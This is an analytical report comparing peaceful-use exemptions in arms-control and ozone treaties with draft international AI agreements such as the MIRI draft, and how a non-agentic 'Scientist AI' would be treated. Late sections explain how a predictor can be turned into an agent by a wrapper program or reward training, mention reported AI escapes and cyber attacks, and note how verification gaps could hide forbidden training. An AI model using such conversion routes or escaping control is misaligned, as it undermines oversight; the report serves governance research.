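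| Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | each state | peaceful purpose, type and quantity | no figure | none | none | few | disputed | hid the Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: Schedule 1 | state, within treaty limits | research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | 1 tonne per country | regular | none | few | high | narrow |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: ordinary industry | each state | peaceful purpose, type and quantity | none | some plants | none | few | moderate | large, mostly peaceful; supplied Syria's chlorine |
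| Chemical Weapons Convention: law enforcement | each state | undefined | none | none | none | other police methods | moderate | supplied tear gas for war; partly narrowed in 2021 |
| Montreal Protocol: essential uses | all members | essential, no feasible alternative | tonnes per year | expert review | with each grant | yes | none | inhaler use ended about 2016 |
| Montreal Protocol: critical uses | all members | market disruption, no feasible alternative | tonnes per year | expert review | with each grant | mostly | none | no applications in 2026 |
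| Montreal Protocol: quarantine and pre-shipment | each state | official pest control | none | reports only | none | for much pre-shipment use | none | little changed since 2012 |
| Montreal Protocol: laboratories | members, for all laboratories at once | laboratory use | none | reports only | none since 2019 | for some uses | none | narrow |
| Montreal Protocol: feedstock | each state | used up in making other chemicals | none | reports only | none | rarely examined | none | grew to almost 2 million tonnes |

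### Whether an outside body decides

The inhaler exemption is the best evidence that outside approval keeps an exemption narrow. Governments needed approval from the treaty's other members for every tonne of CFCs, and those members kept adding conditions until the last applicants stopped applying.

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty fits this explanation least well. Nobody approves military flights to polar stations in advance, and each government judges for itself whether its soldiers are there to support science. Yet armed forces have built no known bases in Antarctica in more than six decades.

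Whaling shows how much the effect of an outside decision depends on the state that receives it. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan in 2014, and within two years Japan was killing whales under a new permit and had withdrawn its consent to similar lawsuits. A government that lost an application to use CFCs in inhalers had less reason to resist, because substitutes were arriving and few factories still made the chemicals.

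### Whether the treaty caps quantities

The one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals fits this explanation best. No member has openly built up a wartime stock of nerve agent under the research and protective exemptions, and a government that tried would exceed a limit that every other member knows.

Laboratory use of ozone-depleting chemicals fits worst, because it stayed small without any limit in tonnes. Laboratories simply don't need much solvent.

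That raises a doubt about the Schedule 1 ceiling too. Negotiators could agree on one tonne because medicine and mask-testing need only grams or kilograms. Nobody has proposed a similar ceiling for chlorine, which waterworks need in bulk. A low cap may therefore reflect legitimate demand that was already low, in which case it would be wrong to credit the cap for the restraint.

Caps also depend on the bargain behind them. Iran kept to the 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium in its 2015 nuclear deal for about a year after the United States withdrew, and then exceeded it.

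### Whether outsiders can tell permitted from forbidden work

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is the most systematic study of this explanation. It argues that almost all military technology has some civil use, so being dual-use can't by itself explain why some arms agreements succeed. In its account, success depends on two properties of the technology.

They call the first property distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civil activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civil development follow separate paths, how states deploy the results, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. The second property, integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. For example, inspectors who visit a shipyard to count battleships also see other ships and how the yard builds them.

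The two properties give four combinations:

- Distinguishable and rarely used technology, such as long-range missiles after 1970, presents the fewest obstacles.
- Indistinguishable but rarely used technology, such as uranium enrichment, needs intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate because it reveals little else.
- Distinguishable and widely used technology, such as warships and aircraft, allows agreements that rely on spying or on tightly limited visits.
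- Indistinguishable and widely used technology, such as cyber weapons, falls into a "dead zone" where states reject almost any agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. They coded 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, and five as neutral. They left out components such as microprocessors, which no treaty limits and which would have added easy successes. But they themselves judged both the properties and the outcomes, and they counted limits imposed on defeated countries alongside freely negotiated treaties.

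Earth orbit fits best. In 1966 an American report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit, and the United States accepted the Outer Space Treaty without inspections. By the late 1970s spacecraft could approach and dock with each other, so the same machine could repair a satellite or sabotage it. When the two governments discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to show how anyone could verify that the shuttle was harmless. The talks stalled. Poor relations alone can't easily explain this, because the same two governments signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles, in June 1979.

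Schedule 1 fits worst, because the sarin in a mask-testing laboratory is identical to the sarin in a shell. Vaynman and Volpe can partly account for this. Few military units handle chemical weapons, so inspecting them reveals little about the rest of an army. But they score biology since 1953 the same as chemistry, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, little use by armed forces and wide use in industry. They still put chemistry among the technologies that inspectors can manage and biology in the dead zone, which matches what happened but doesn't follow from the scores. Some of the difference may exist because germs can multiply from a tiny sample, and because the Cold War ended before governments concluded the chemical treaty.

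Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964, American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos, and space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. But Hickey, in a study that Hatz reviews, argues that making permitted systems technically easier to tell apart would help verification.

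### When inspection exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states may refuse inspections that could expose cheating, because inspection also reveals things that would help an enemy attack. They use this to explain why arms control is rare even though arms races waste money and both sides should therefore prefer an agreement.

In their model, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period the attempt succeeds with probability $\lambda$, and if it hasn't succeeded yet, the monitors detect it with probability $\tau$. The new weapon would bring a gain $G$ and each attempt costs $k$. The most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance is $S$. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state complies if

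$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

The left side is the expected loss from being found out, which includes the loss after a successful attempt because the other state learns of it anyway. The right side is the temptation to cheat. If $\lambda$ is 10 per cent, $S$ is 10, $k$ is 1 and $G$ is 60, the monitors need at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If the weapon's value, $G$, is 80, they need 67 per cent.

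Openness also has a maximum safe level. Above it, the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned for an attack or a buildup of its own forces than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this, no deal is possible.

A peaceful-use exemption can make both sides of this problem worse. Permitted plants give a state skills and equipment that raise its chance of quick success. They also make forbidden work harder to recognise from outside, so monitors need more access to sites that may hold other secrets.

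Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had both hidden the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime, while the US government took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

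Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how little war material it had. Better equipment later reduced how much inspections exposed. For the 1987 American-Soviet treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

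Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but they can't be used to estimate how often fear of exposure is the deciding obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman chose the three periods for their variety rather than at random.

Their argument fits several rows of the table. Inspectors at a civil reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments have accepted regular nuclear safeguards. The 2015 deal gave inspectors wide access to Iran's civil plants but no monitoring of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. In 2001 the United States rejected inspections for the biological treaty, saying in part that they would expose trade secrets and defence weaknesses.

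The two theories explain the success of the 1970s missile talks differently. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Both changes happened within a few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

Other writers see a different main difficulty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both governments must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states also negotiate to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that this motive doesn't explain why agreements are so rare, since even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's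 summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects instead that Washington often hesitates to act on violations it knows about because it wants to protect the agreement. North Korea's case supports the point that detection isn't enough. Inspectors found that its plutonium declaration was false years before its first bomb test, but other governments didn't stop the programme. The institute's broader claim, that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical, is harder to reconcile with the 1987 missile treaty.

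### How many states want the forbidden thing

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty is the strongest evidence that exemptions stay narrow when governments have little to gain from abusing them. No government has needed an Antarctic military base badly enough to break the treaty, so the clause has rarely had to restrain anyone. Of the cases considered, it gives the least support to the explanation that outside approval keeps exemptions narrow.

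The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst fit for the explanation that exemptions stay narrow when few states want to exploit them. The United States had renounced germ weapons before the treaty, and most members had no programme to give up, yet the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Whaling is a milder example, since only a handful of countries wanted to continue commercial hunting. The number of interested states is therefore a poor guide to risk if one of them is powerful and believes its rival is cheating, as Soviet officials did.

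Demand can also change after a treaty takes effect. Substitutes removed most of the reason to want CFCs. No product has similarly replaced nuclear deterrents for governments that feel threatened, although alliances sometimes have.

### Comparisons within one treaty

Governments accept strict rules most readily when they have little to lose, so strict clauses and weak demand tend to occur together. The most useful evidence about which of the two kept an exemption narrow comes from cases where only one changed.

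The wording of Article VIII of the whaling convention did not change, so the sharp rise in Japan's permit catches after the moratorium must have come from greater demand for permits.

The Outer Space Treaty allows a comparison between two places instead of two periods. Its negotiators accepted a strict rule for the Moon and a loose one for orbit, which already mattered to their armed forces. Military demand for orbit therefore came before the rule and shaped it.

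Methyl bromide is the best evidence that an exemption's terms themselves affect how narrow it stays. Critical-use exemptions for growers required an application, and by 2026 no government was applying. Quarantine and pre-shipment users needed no permission, and their total use hardly fell. The comparison is imperfect because importing countries require some of the quarantine treatment. But much of the pre-shipment use has alternatives and probably survives because nobody has to justify it. Critical uses had an application requirement, a cap and an annual expiry, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

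### The programmes nobody has found

The table lists an exemption as narrow if nobody has shown otherwise. A successful covert programme would look the same as compliance.

Counting exposed violations would make the nuclear treaty look worse than the biological one because it is better inspected. The IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards since 1991, while the biological treaty has no inspectors to find breaches. The West learned the scale of the Soviet germ programme mainly because senior insiders defected, and there is no way to know how many other programmes stayed hidden because nobody defected.

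The sixteen rows also come from only eight agreements, and five of the rows belong to the Montreal Protocol, where hidden weapons were not a concern. Without those five, the table has only two narrow exemptions that states have used. The table omits failed proposals, such as the Baruch Plan, so it can't show which exemptions might have rescued a negotiation. Hatz notes similar warnings from historians of the nuclear analogy. Ord writes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution against generalising from a single case.

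### If the treaties had allowed no exemptions

A complete ban would be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, civil and military, so that inspectors would not have had to tell army trucks from ordinary ones. They add that the loss of civil vehicles might have been too great for any deal to be viable, and that their model does not cover such bans.

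They also compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The production ban would have been easier to monitor, because production needs a few large plants that work slowly, whereas weapon assembly is small, quick and easy to disguise. The NPT instead permits production under safeguards.

The disadvantage of a complete ban is that fewer states might join. Let $p$ be the chance that a member with an exemption builds the weapon, $b$ the chance under a complete ban, and $q$ the chance for a state that stays outside. If a share $s$ of states would refuse to join without the exemption, then the exemption leads to fewer weapons programmes when

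$$p < (1-s)\,b + s\,q$$

With invented figures of 3 per cent for $p$, 1 per cent for $b$ and 15 per cent for $q$, the two sides are equal when one state in seven stays out. If more than that would stay out, the exemption is the safer choice. The formula treats all states alike, although losing a superpower matters far more than losing a country with no laboratories.

Nobody knows the real values. Fuhrmann's and Miller's studies conflict, and even the difference between $p$ and $b$ is hard to estimate for nuclear energy. There is a little evidence about $s$. Australia and Canada, neither of which was building a bomb, were among the states that refused in 2004 to give up the option of enrichment, so a ban on it might have kept out states that posed little danger. But 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, which few of them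 had any peaceful reason to exceed.

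## Exemptions in draft AI agreements, 2023 to 2026

Researchers, not governments, have written the detailed drafts of an agreement to limit AI. Most of these permit AI according to its training compute, its application or the country that hosts it, so a large non-agentic system would often need special permission. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed on any limits to which an exemption could apply.

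### The MIRI draft of 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its governance team published a draft agreement to stop anyone from building it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training, so the draft limits training compute instead.

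| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | no report or approval |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | banned |
| Further training, above $10^{23}$ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | banned |

The ban was strict even by 2025 standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models were over the limit.

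Members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about $1.58 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would need about two years at full speed to reach the ban:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

A fixed ceiling would still permit more capable systems every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a lawful run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and a model trained with nine times as much compute as that after three. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

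### Carve-outs above the ban

Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft lets the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, authorise exceptions to these limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. An exception can permit supervised training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, or create a presumption that the body will approve smaller runs that would normally need approval.

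Compared with the older treaties, Article IV(4) is strict about who can grant an exemption but lenient about the conditions. A government cannot grant itself an exemption the way whaling governments could. The article sets no upper limit and no expiry date, and the applicant doesn't have to show that a smaller or narrower model would be inadequate. The essential-use rules for ozone-depleting chemicals imposed all three kinds of requirement.

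### Who can move the lines

The technical body can propose changes to the compute thresholds, the list of approved techniques and the boundaries of restricted research. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, supervises it. Either country can veto any of the body's decisions, including a decision to create an exemption.

In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change a compute threshold, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and again either member can block approval. The emergency provision doesn't mention exemptions. If the technical body tried to withdraw one, the country that benefited from it could apparently veto the withdrawal.

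The council can amend the whole agreement by consensus, while other members can only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Developing countries have long complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides what they may buy, and they could make the same complaint about this council.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It*, gave more countries a vote. An exemption needed a two-thirds majority on a council of 15, which included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A training run was also approved if the inspectorate did not respond within 30 days, though the inspectorate could extend that period. The November draft requires written consent from both superpowers' inspectors. This makes the exemption harder to get, and permission for a Brazilian or Indian laboratory could depend on relations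 between Washington and Beijing.

### Research that stays unrestricted

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Research on specific applications remains unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The article encourages work on drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, and also names scientific discovery as an application. A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member, decides which restricted research members may continue under monitoring and which they must stop.

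The permission in Article VIII covers research but does not lift the limits on training. A laboratory could research drug discovery, for example, but to train a drug-discovery model with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, it would still need approval from both inspectors and could use only techniques on the approved list.

This list names the only permitted methods, so a new method may not be used in such runs until the technical body adds it. Inspectors would treat an unlisted method as evidence of forbidden research.

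### Where a general-purpose Scientist AI would fall

The MIRI draft's definition of AI covers systems that do tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions", whether or not they are agents. It therefore includes a system that only predicts.

A version of Scientist AI that compared theories about one disease might count as application-specific research. But Bengio and his colleagues want a general model of the world that can answer questions in any field. Work on training such a system would probably be restricted because it aims to improve general reasoning. The draft's commentary would also allow restrictions on research outside machine learning if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence, so an unusual design would not exempt the system.

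Article II of the MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised training above its compute limits is aimed at superintelligence. It would not help Scientist AI's designers to argue that a system that only reports probabilities cannot carry out a plan to destroy humanity. The Chemical Weapons Convention also treats toxic chemicals as weapons by default, but it lets the holder justify their purpose and quantity, whereas the MIRI draft requires developers to get permission before training.

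The best route would be a carve-out for Scientist AI, perhaps as a safety measure, since its designers hope to use it to screen other systems' actions. The designers would have to convince the director-general that it was safe and then hope that neither superpower objected. The director-general might hesitate, since Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agentic behaviour could arise in it in several subtle ways.

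The draft is more lenient towards agents that already exist. Members could keep running models trained before the agreement if inspectors could verify that nobody was using the chips for banned activities. Software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks does not have to change the model's parameters, so it would not count as training. A company could therefore run an old model as an agent even though the draft would ban a large new Scientist AI.

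Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. They warned that a later agreement might also have to control how people run models. That warning seems more urgent after the escapes and cyber attacks that Bengio described in September 2026.

### Other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP two years earlier. Its treaty is stricter because it prohibits possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them, and it has no exemptions for particular applications. It also bans human-level AI of any size, defined by performance on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Under that definition, a sufficiently capable Scientist AI would be illegal even if it never took any actions.

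The treaty addresses the demand for peaceful uses by promising to share the benefits of safe AI globally. A future international agency could lift the ceiling if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superintelligent AI safely.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closer to drawing the line at agency. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would permit "tool AI", which does not combine all three, but he would also cap compute. Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but not autonomous, so it would probably qualify if it stayed below the cap.

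Bengio proposed a ban on AI agents in 2023, according to the headline of AI Safety Newsletter's *Examples of AI safety progress*. A ban confined to agents would leave non-agentic systems lawful without a separate exemption. But it would still need rules on who classifies a system and how inspectors check the classification.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the team's paper on disinterested predictors. A developer could cite that paper when applying for an exemption, but it isn't a treaty clause.

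In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes AI institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would promote AI and check that countries develop it safely, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Under a companion agreement on chips, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

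Belfield would leave most small-scale computing alone, since the regulated chips are roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Regulators would look closely only at training above about $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in the MIRI ban, and this limit would rise over time. Scientist AI would be lawful in a compliant country, but so would an agent of the same size that passed the same tests. Belfield expects the agency to consist mainly of American allies, without China, and acknowledges that outsiders might resent the arrangement as they resent the NPT.

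| Proposal | Main limit | What stays open | A very large Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | $10^{24}$ FLOP, and a ban on human-level AI | smaller, less capable systems | banned |
| Belfield | safety standards, enforced through access to chips | development in compliant countries | permitted after checks |
| Aguirre | combined autonomy, generality and intelligence; a compute cap | tool AI | banned above the cap |
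| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP, and limits on research | narrow applications and existing models | banned without a carve-out |

### When the limits should end

An exemption lets some activities continue during a ban, while an exit clause determines when the ban itself ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) studied exit clauses in eight earlier agreements or families of agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol. None specified conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its goal. The clauses mostly dealt with members leaving early.

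Finke recommends an initial five-year term for a cap on training compute. During the term, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Under Finke's plan, restrictions would lapse if members failed to renew them, so a developer that wanted fewer limits could gain by obstructing the talks. Delay had the opposite effect under the Montreal Protocol's essential-use exemption. If the members did nothing, the permission lapsed and the company lost its CFCs. Finke expects companies to spend heavily on meeting the conditions whether or not their systems are safe.

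Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. This would prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, when it kept its reactor and the spent fuel rods that inspectors had been guarding. But a government might refuse to join an agreement with that condition.

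One of Finke's suggestions is that an agreement could restrict systems that can autonomously copy themselves, carry out cyber attacks or do much of today's intellectual work, whatever their training compute. This comes close to a rule about agency. It might not need an exit clause, because it would target the dangerous abilities directly. But Finke adds that nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around.

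### Objections to letting a committee decide

Critics of Article VIII of the MIRI draft have focused on the body that would interpret it. In one online discussion, a commenter summarised the article as creating a committee that decides what counts as research into general AI and then bans it. The commenter supported a ban but worried that a committee under pressure to relax the rules could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. But a broad boundary would stop harmless work and make the agreement harder to pass.

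The commenter suggested two possible tests. Researchers might have to declare a specific task, such as modelling how proteins interact, and "predicting text" would be too broad. Or the rule could ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into another field. Scientist AI would probably fail both tests, because its designers want one system to reason about every field. A member of the drafting team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

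According to the draft's own commentary, the objection is partly right. The draft's definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers and image recognition, but a definition limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by another method.

Another criticism applies to compute limits in general. The G7 countries' AI principles concentrate on the most advanced models, and *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that this confuses capability with agency. Much of what makes a system agentic is the software around the model, which lets it use tools and keeps it working in a loop. If that is right, a limit on training compute would catch some harmless predictors and miss agents built around smaller models.

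### Where governments stand in December 2026

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. China's foreign ministry described the dialogue's subject as the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This description is the closest the published outcome comes to mentioning permitted uses.

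On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither the dialogue nor the channel commits either country to limit training, and the governments have not presented them as a binding treaty.

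Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a way to report incidents, not comprehensive governance of AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Both governments would first need to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. The channel could therefore give them a practical reason to define an agent, although they have not said they will.

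The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training. It leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. The European Union's AI Act, which is a law rather than a treaty between rivals, exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Both exemptions depend on what a system is for or whether it is in use, and an agent built only for research could qualify.

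MIRI's *Summary* of its draft proposes gradual steps from today's diplomacy to a full agreement. Early on, the United States and China would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would later negotiate limits that inspectors could verify. The new incident channel fits the early steps, but the two governments have not announced plans to notify each other of training runs.

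## How each type of exemption would work for non-agentic AI

An AI agreement could copy at least five kinds of exemption from the older treaties, and each would treat the same laboratory differently. All five would have trouble with conversion, which means turning a permitted predictor into an agent by adding software or more training.

Suppose an agreement restricts agentic AI and bans any training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, unless an exemption applies. A national laboratory wants to train a non-agentic biology predictor with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The system would estimate how proteins, cells and viruses behave, and the laboratory would first use it to predict which mutations let a flu virus escape existing vaccines. Staff would read the answers and run any experiments themselves. Training would take about 73 days on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per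 cent of peak speed.

### The laboratory under five rules

Under a self-issued permit, as in the whaling convention, the laboratory's own government would approve the run and notify the other members. This would stop a company or university that trained a large model without its government's consent, and it would put the plan on record for others to criticise. It would not stop a government that wanted to train an agent and described it as a predictor. Demand for permits would also jump once the agreement took effect, because a permit would be the only lawful way to train a large model. A government with idle data centres would have a reason to find research that used them.

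A right with safeguards, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let the laboratory train a predictor of any size if it declared the project and admitted inspectors. The inspectors would compare what the chips could have computed with what the laboratory says they computed, which should expose a second large training run at the same site. But if they could verify the run only to within 5 per cent, $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP could be unaccounted for. The MIRI draft bans further training of an older model above $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a forbidden run of more than twice that size could go undetected. Inspectors would also miss an undeclared cluster, and nothing would prevent the laboratory from training a predictor ten times larger the next year.

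With an uninspected purpose test, as in the Biological Weapons Convention, each government would decide for itself whether the type and size of a system had a peaceful justification. The rule would cover designs that nobody has invented yet. An employee who saw colleagues training an agent would also have a clear violation to report. If no employee reported it, other members would probably never find out. A government might train a dangerous agent and call it defensive research into other countries' agents.

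Members could add ceilings to the purpose test, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They might allow each country $10^{25}$ FLOP of exempted training a year at a single declared site, in which case this run would use half the allowance. This would stop a country from building a series of huge predictors under the research label, whatever its motives. But a ceiling on training, unlike one on sarin, wouldn't limit how much a country can use, because it could copy one permitted model and run it on thousands of machines at once.

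The strictest rule would be an annual application like the one for essential uses of ozone-depleting chemicals. The laboratory would have to show that the work was necessary for health, that no smaller model would do, and that it couldn't use an existing model, much as inhaler companies had to use existing stocks first. Reviewers would probably catch a training run that was merely convenient. They would still miss a secret one, as the ozone reviewers missed illegal CFC-11, and they might reject a good application to hold back a rival.

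Expiry would also work differently. An inhaler factory needed new CFCs every year, but a trained model lasts indefinitely, so after 73 days the laboratory would have no reason to apply again. The permission would therefore have to cover running the model as well as training it. When the permission lapsed, the laboratory would have to delete or lock away the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it.

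### Would the plan be reasonable?

The whaling judgment's test could strengthen any of these rules, because it compares the size of a programme with the questions it is meant to answer. Before training, the laboratory would need to write a dated analysis of whether a smaller model or ordinary experiments could answer its questions. It would then have to justify the figure of $5 \times 10^{24}$.

Suppose its pilot runs show that prediction error falls slowly as compute $C$ grows:

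$$\text{error} \propto C^{-0.1}$$

The exponent is invented for the example. The table shows how much compute the laboratory would need to improve on a model trained with the permitted $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Reduction in error | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 15% | $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 20% | $9.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 25% | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

As with Japan's sample sizes, a small change in the goal greatly changes the total. The laboratory would have to explain why vaccine research needs a 15 per cent improvement when 10 per cent would take little more than half the compute. If it couldn't, reviewers might suspect that it had chosen the goal to match what its cluster could do in a season.

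The best evidence would probably be a mismatch between the laboratory's own records and the system's stated purpose. A biology predictor needs protein sequences, experimental results and scientific papers. It has little need for recordings of people operating computers, and it doesn't need rewards for completing tasks. A reviewer could notice either without being an expert in machine learning.

The judgment's other factors are easy to apply to AI. The project should have an end date and intermediate targets, publish predictions that others can test, and work with outside scientists. The laboratory could sell access to the predictor, but it could not make the model larger than the research required in order to earn more.

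Timing is a bigger problem. The International Court of Justice ruled on Japan's programme more than eight years after it began, and a ruling that late would come long after the laboratory had built its model. Someone would have to apply the test before training. Even then, a laboratory could satisfy every factor and produce a predictor that someone else converts into an agent.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

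*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an early essay on the problem by the writer Gwern, quotes a distinction drawn by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky meant this to be reassuring, since Google Maps can suggest a route without wanting anything, but it also shows that a tool and an agent can differ only in that last step.

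A short program can supply the missing step. It lists possible actions $a$, asks the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the best:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{situation}, a)$$

The program then adds the result to its description of the situation and queries the predictor again. The predictor only reports probabilities. The program contains the goal, as well as the memory that Scientist AI lacks between questions.

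The danger of the resulting agent depends on which subjects the predictor was trained on. If connected to laboratory robots, the biology predictor could help someone make a virus spread more easily. It would be useless for planning a cyber attack, because it would not have been trained on anything about computer networks. A general Scientist AI could help with both.

A general predictor could also be turned back into something like an ordinary chatbot. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could, in principle, recover a language model's predictions from Scientist AI by asking it how likely each possible next word in a text is. They make this point to show that their design loses no ability, and they haven't tested it. If they are right, someone could use an exempted system to imitate people, including how they pursue goals. Companies already build agents on models that do this.

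The other route is to train the system further, rewarding it for what its outputs achieve. Bengio and colleagues accept that their safety argument does not cover a predictor trained this way, and that such training brings back the pressures they designed the predictor to avoid.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself to carry it out, since the tool is often the most capable resource its owner has. This concern applies to systems that search for plans. The laboratory's predictor would only score plans it was given, but the program described above would add the search.

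### Why people would want to convert it

Gwern's essay gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools, one of which is speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving everything else can at most double its speed, so the firm has a strong incentive to remove the supervisor. This argument is much weaker in biology. If an experiment takes three weeks and staff need a day to choose the next one, removing the staff saves less than 5 per cent of the time.

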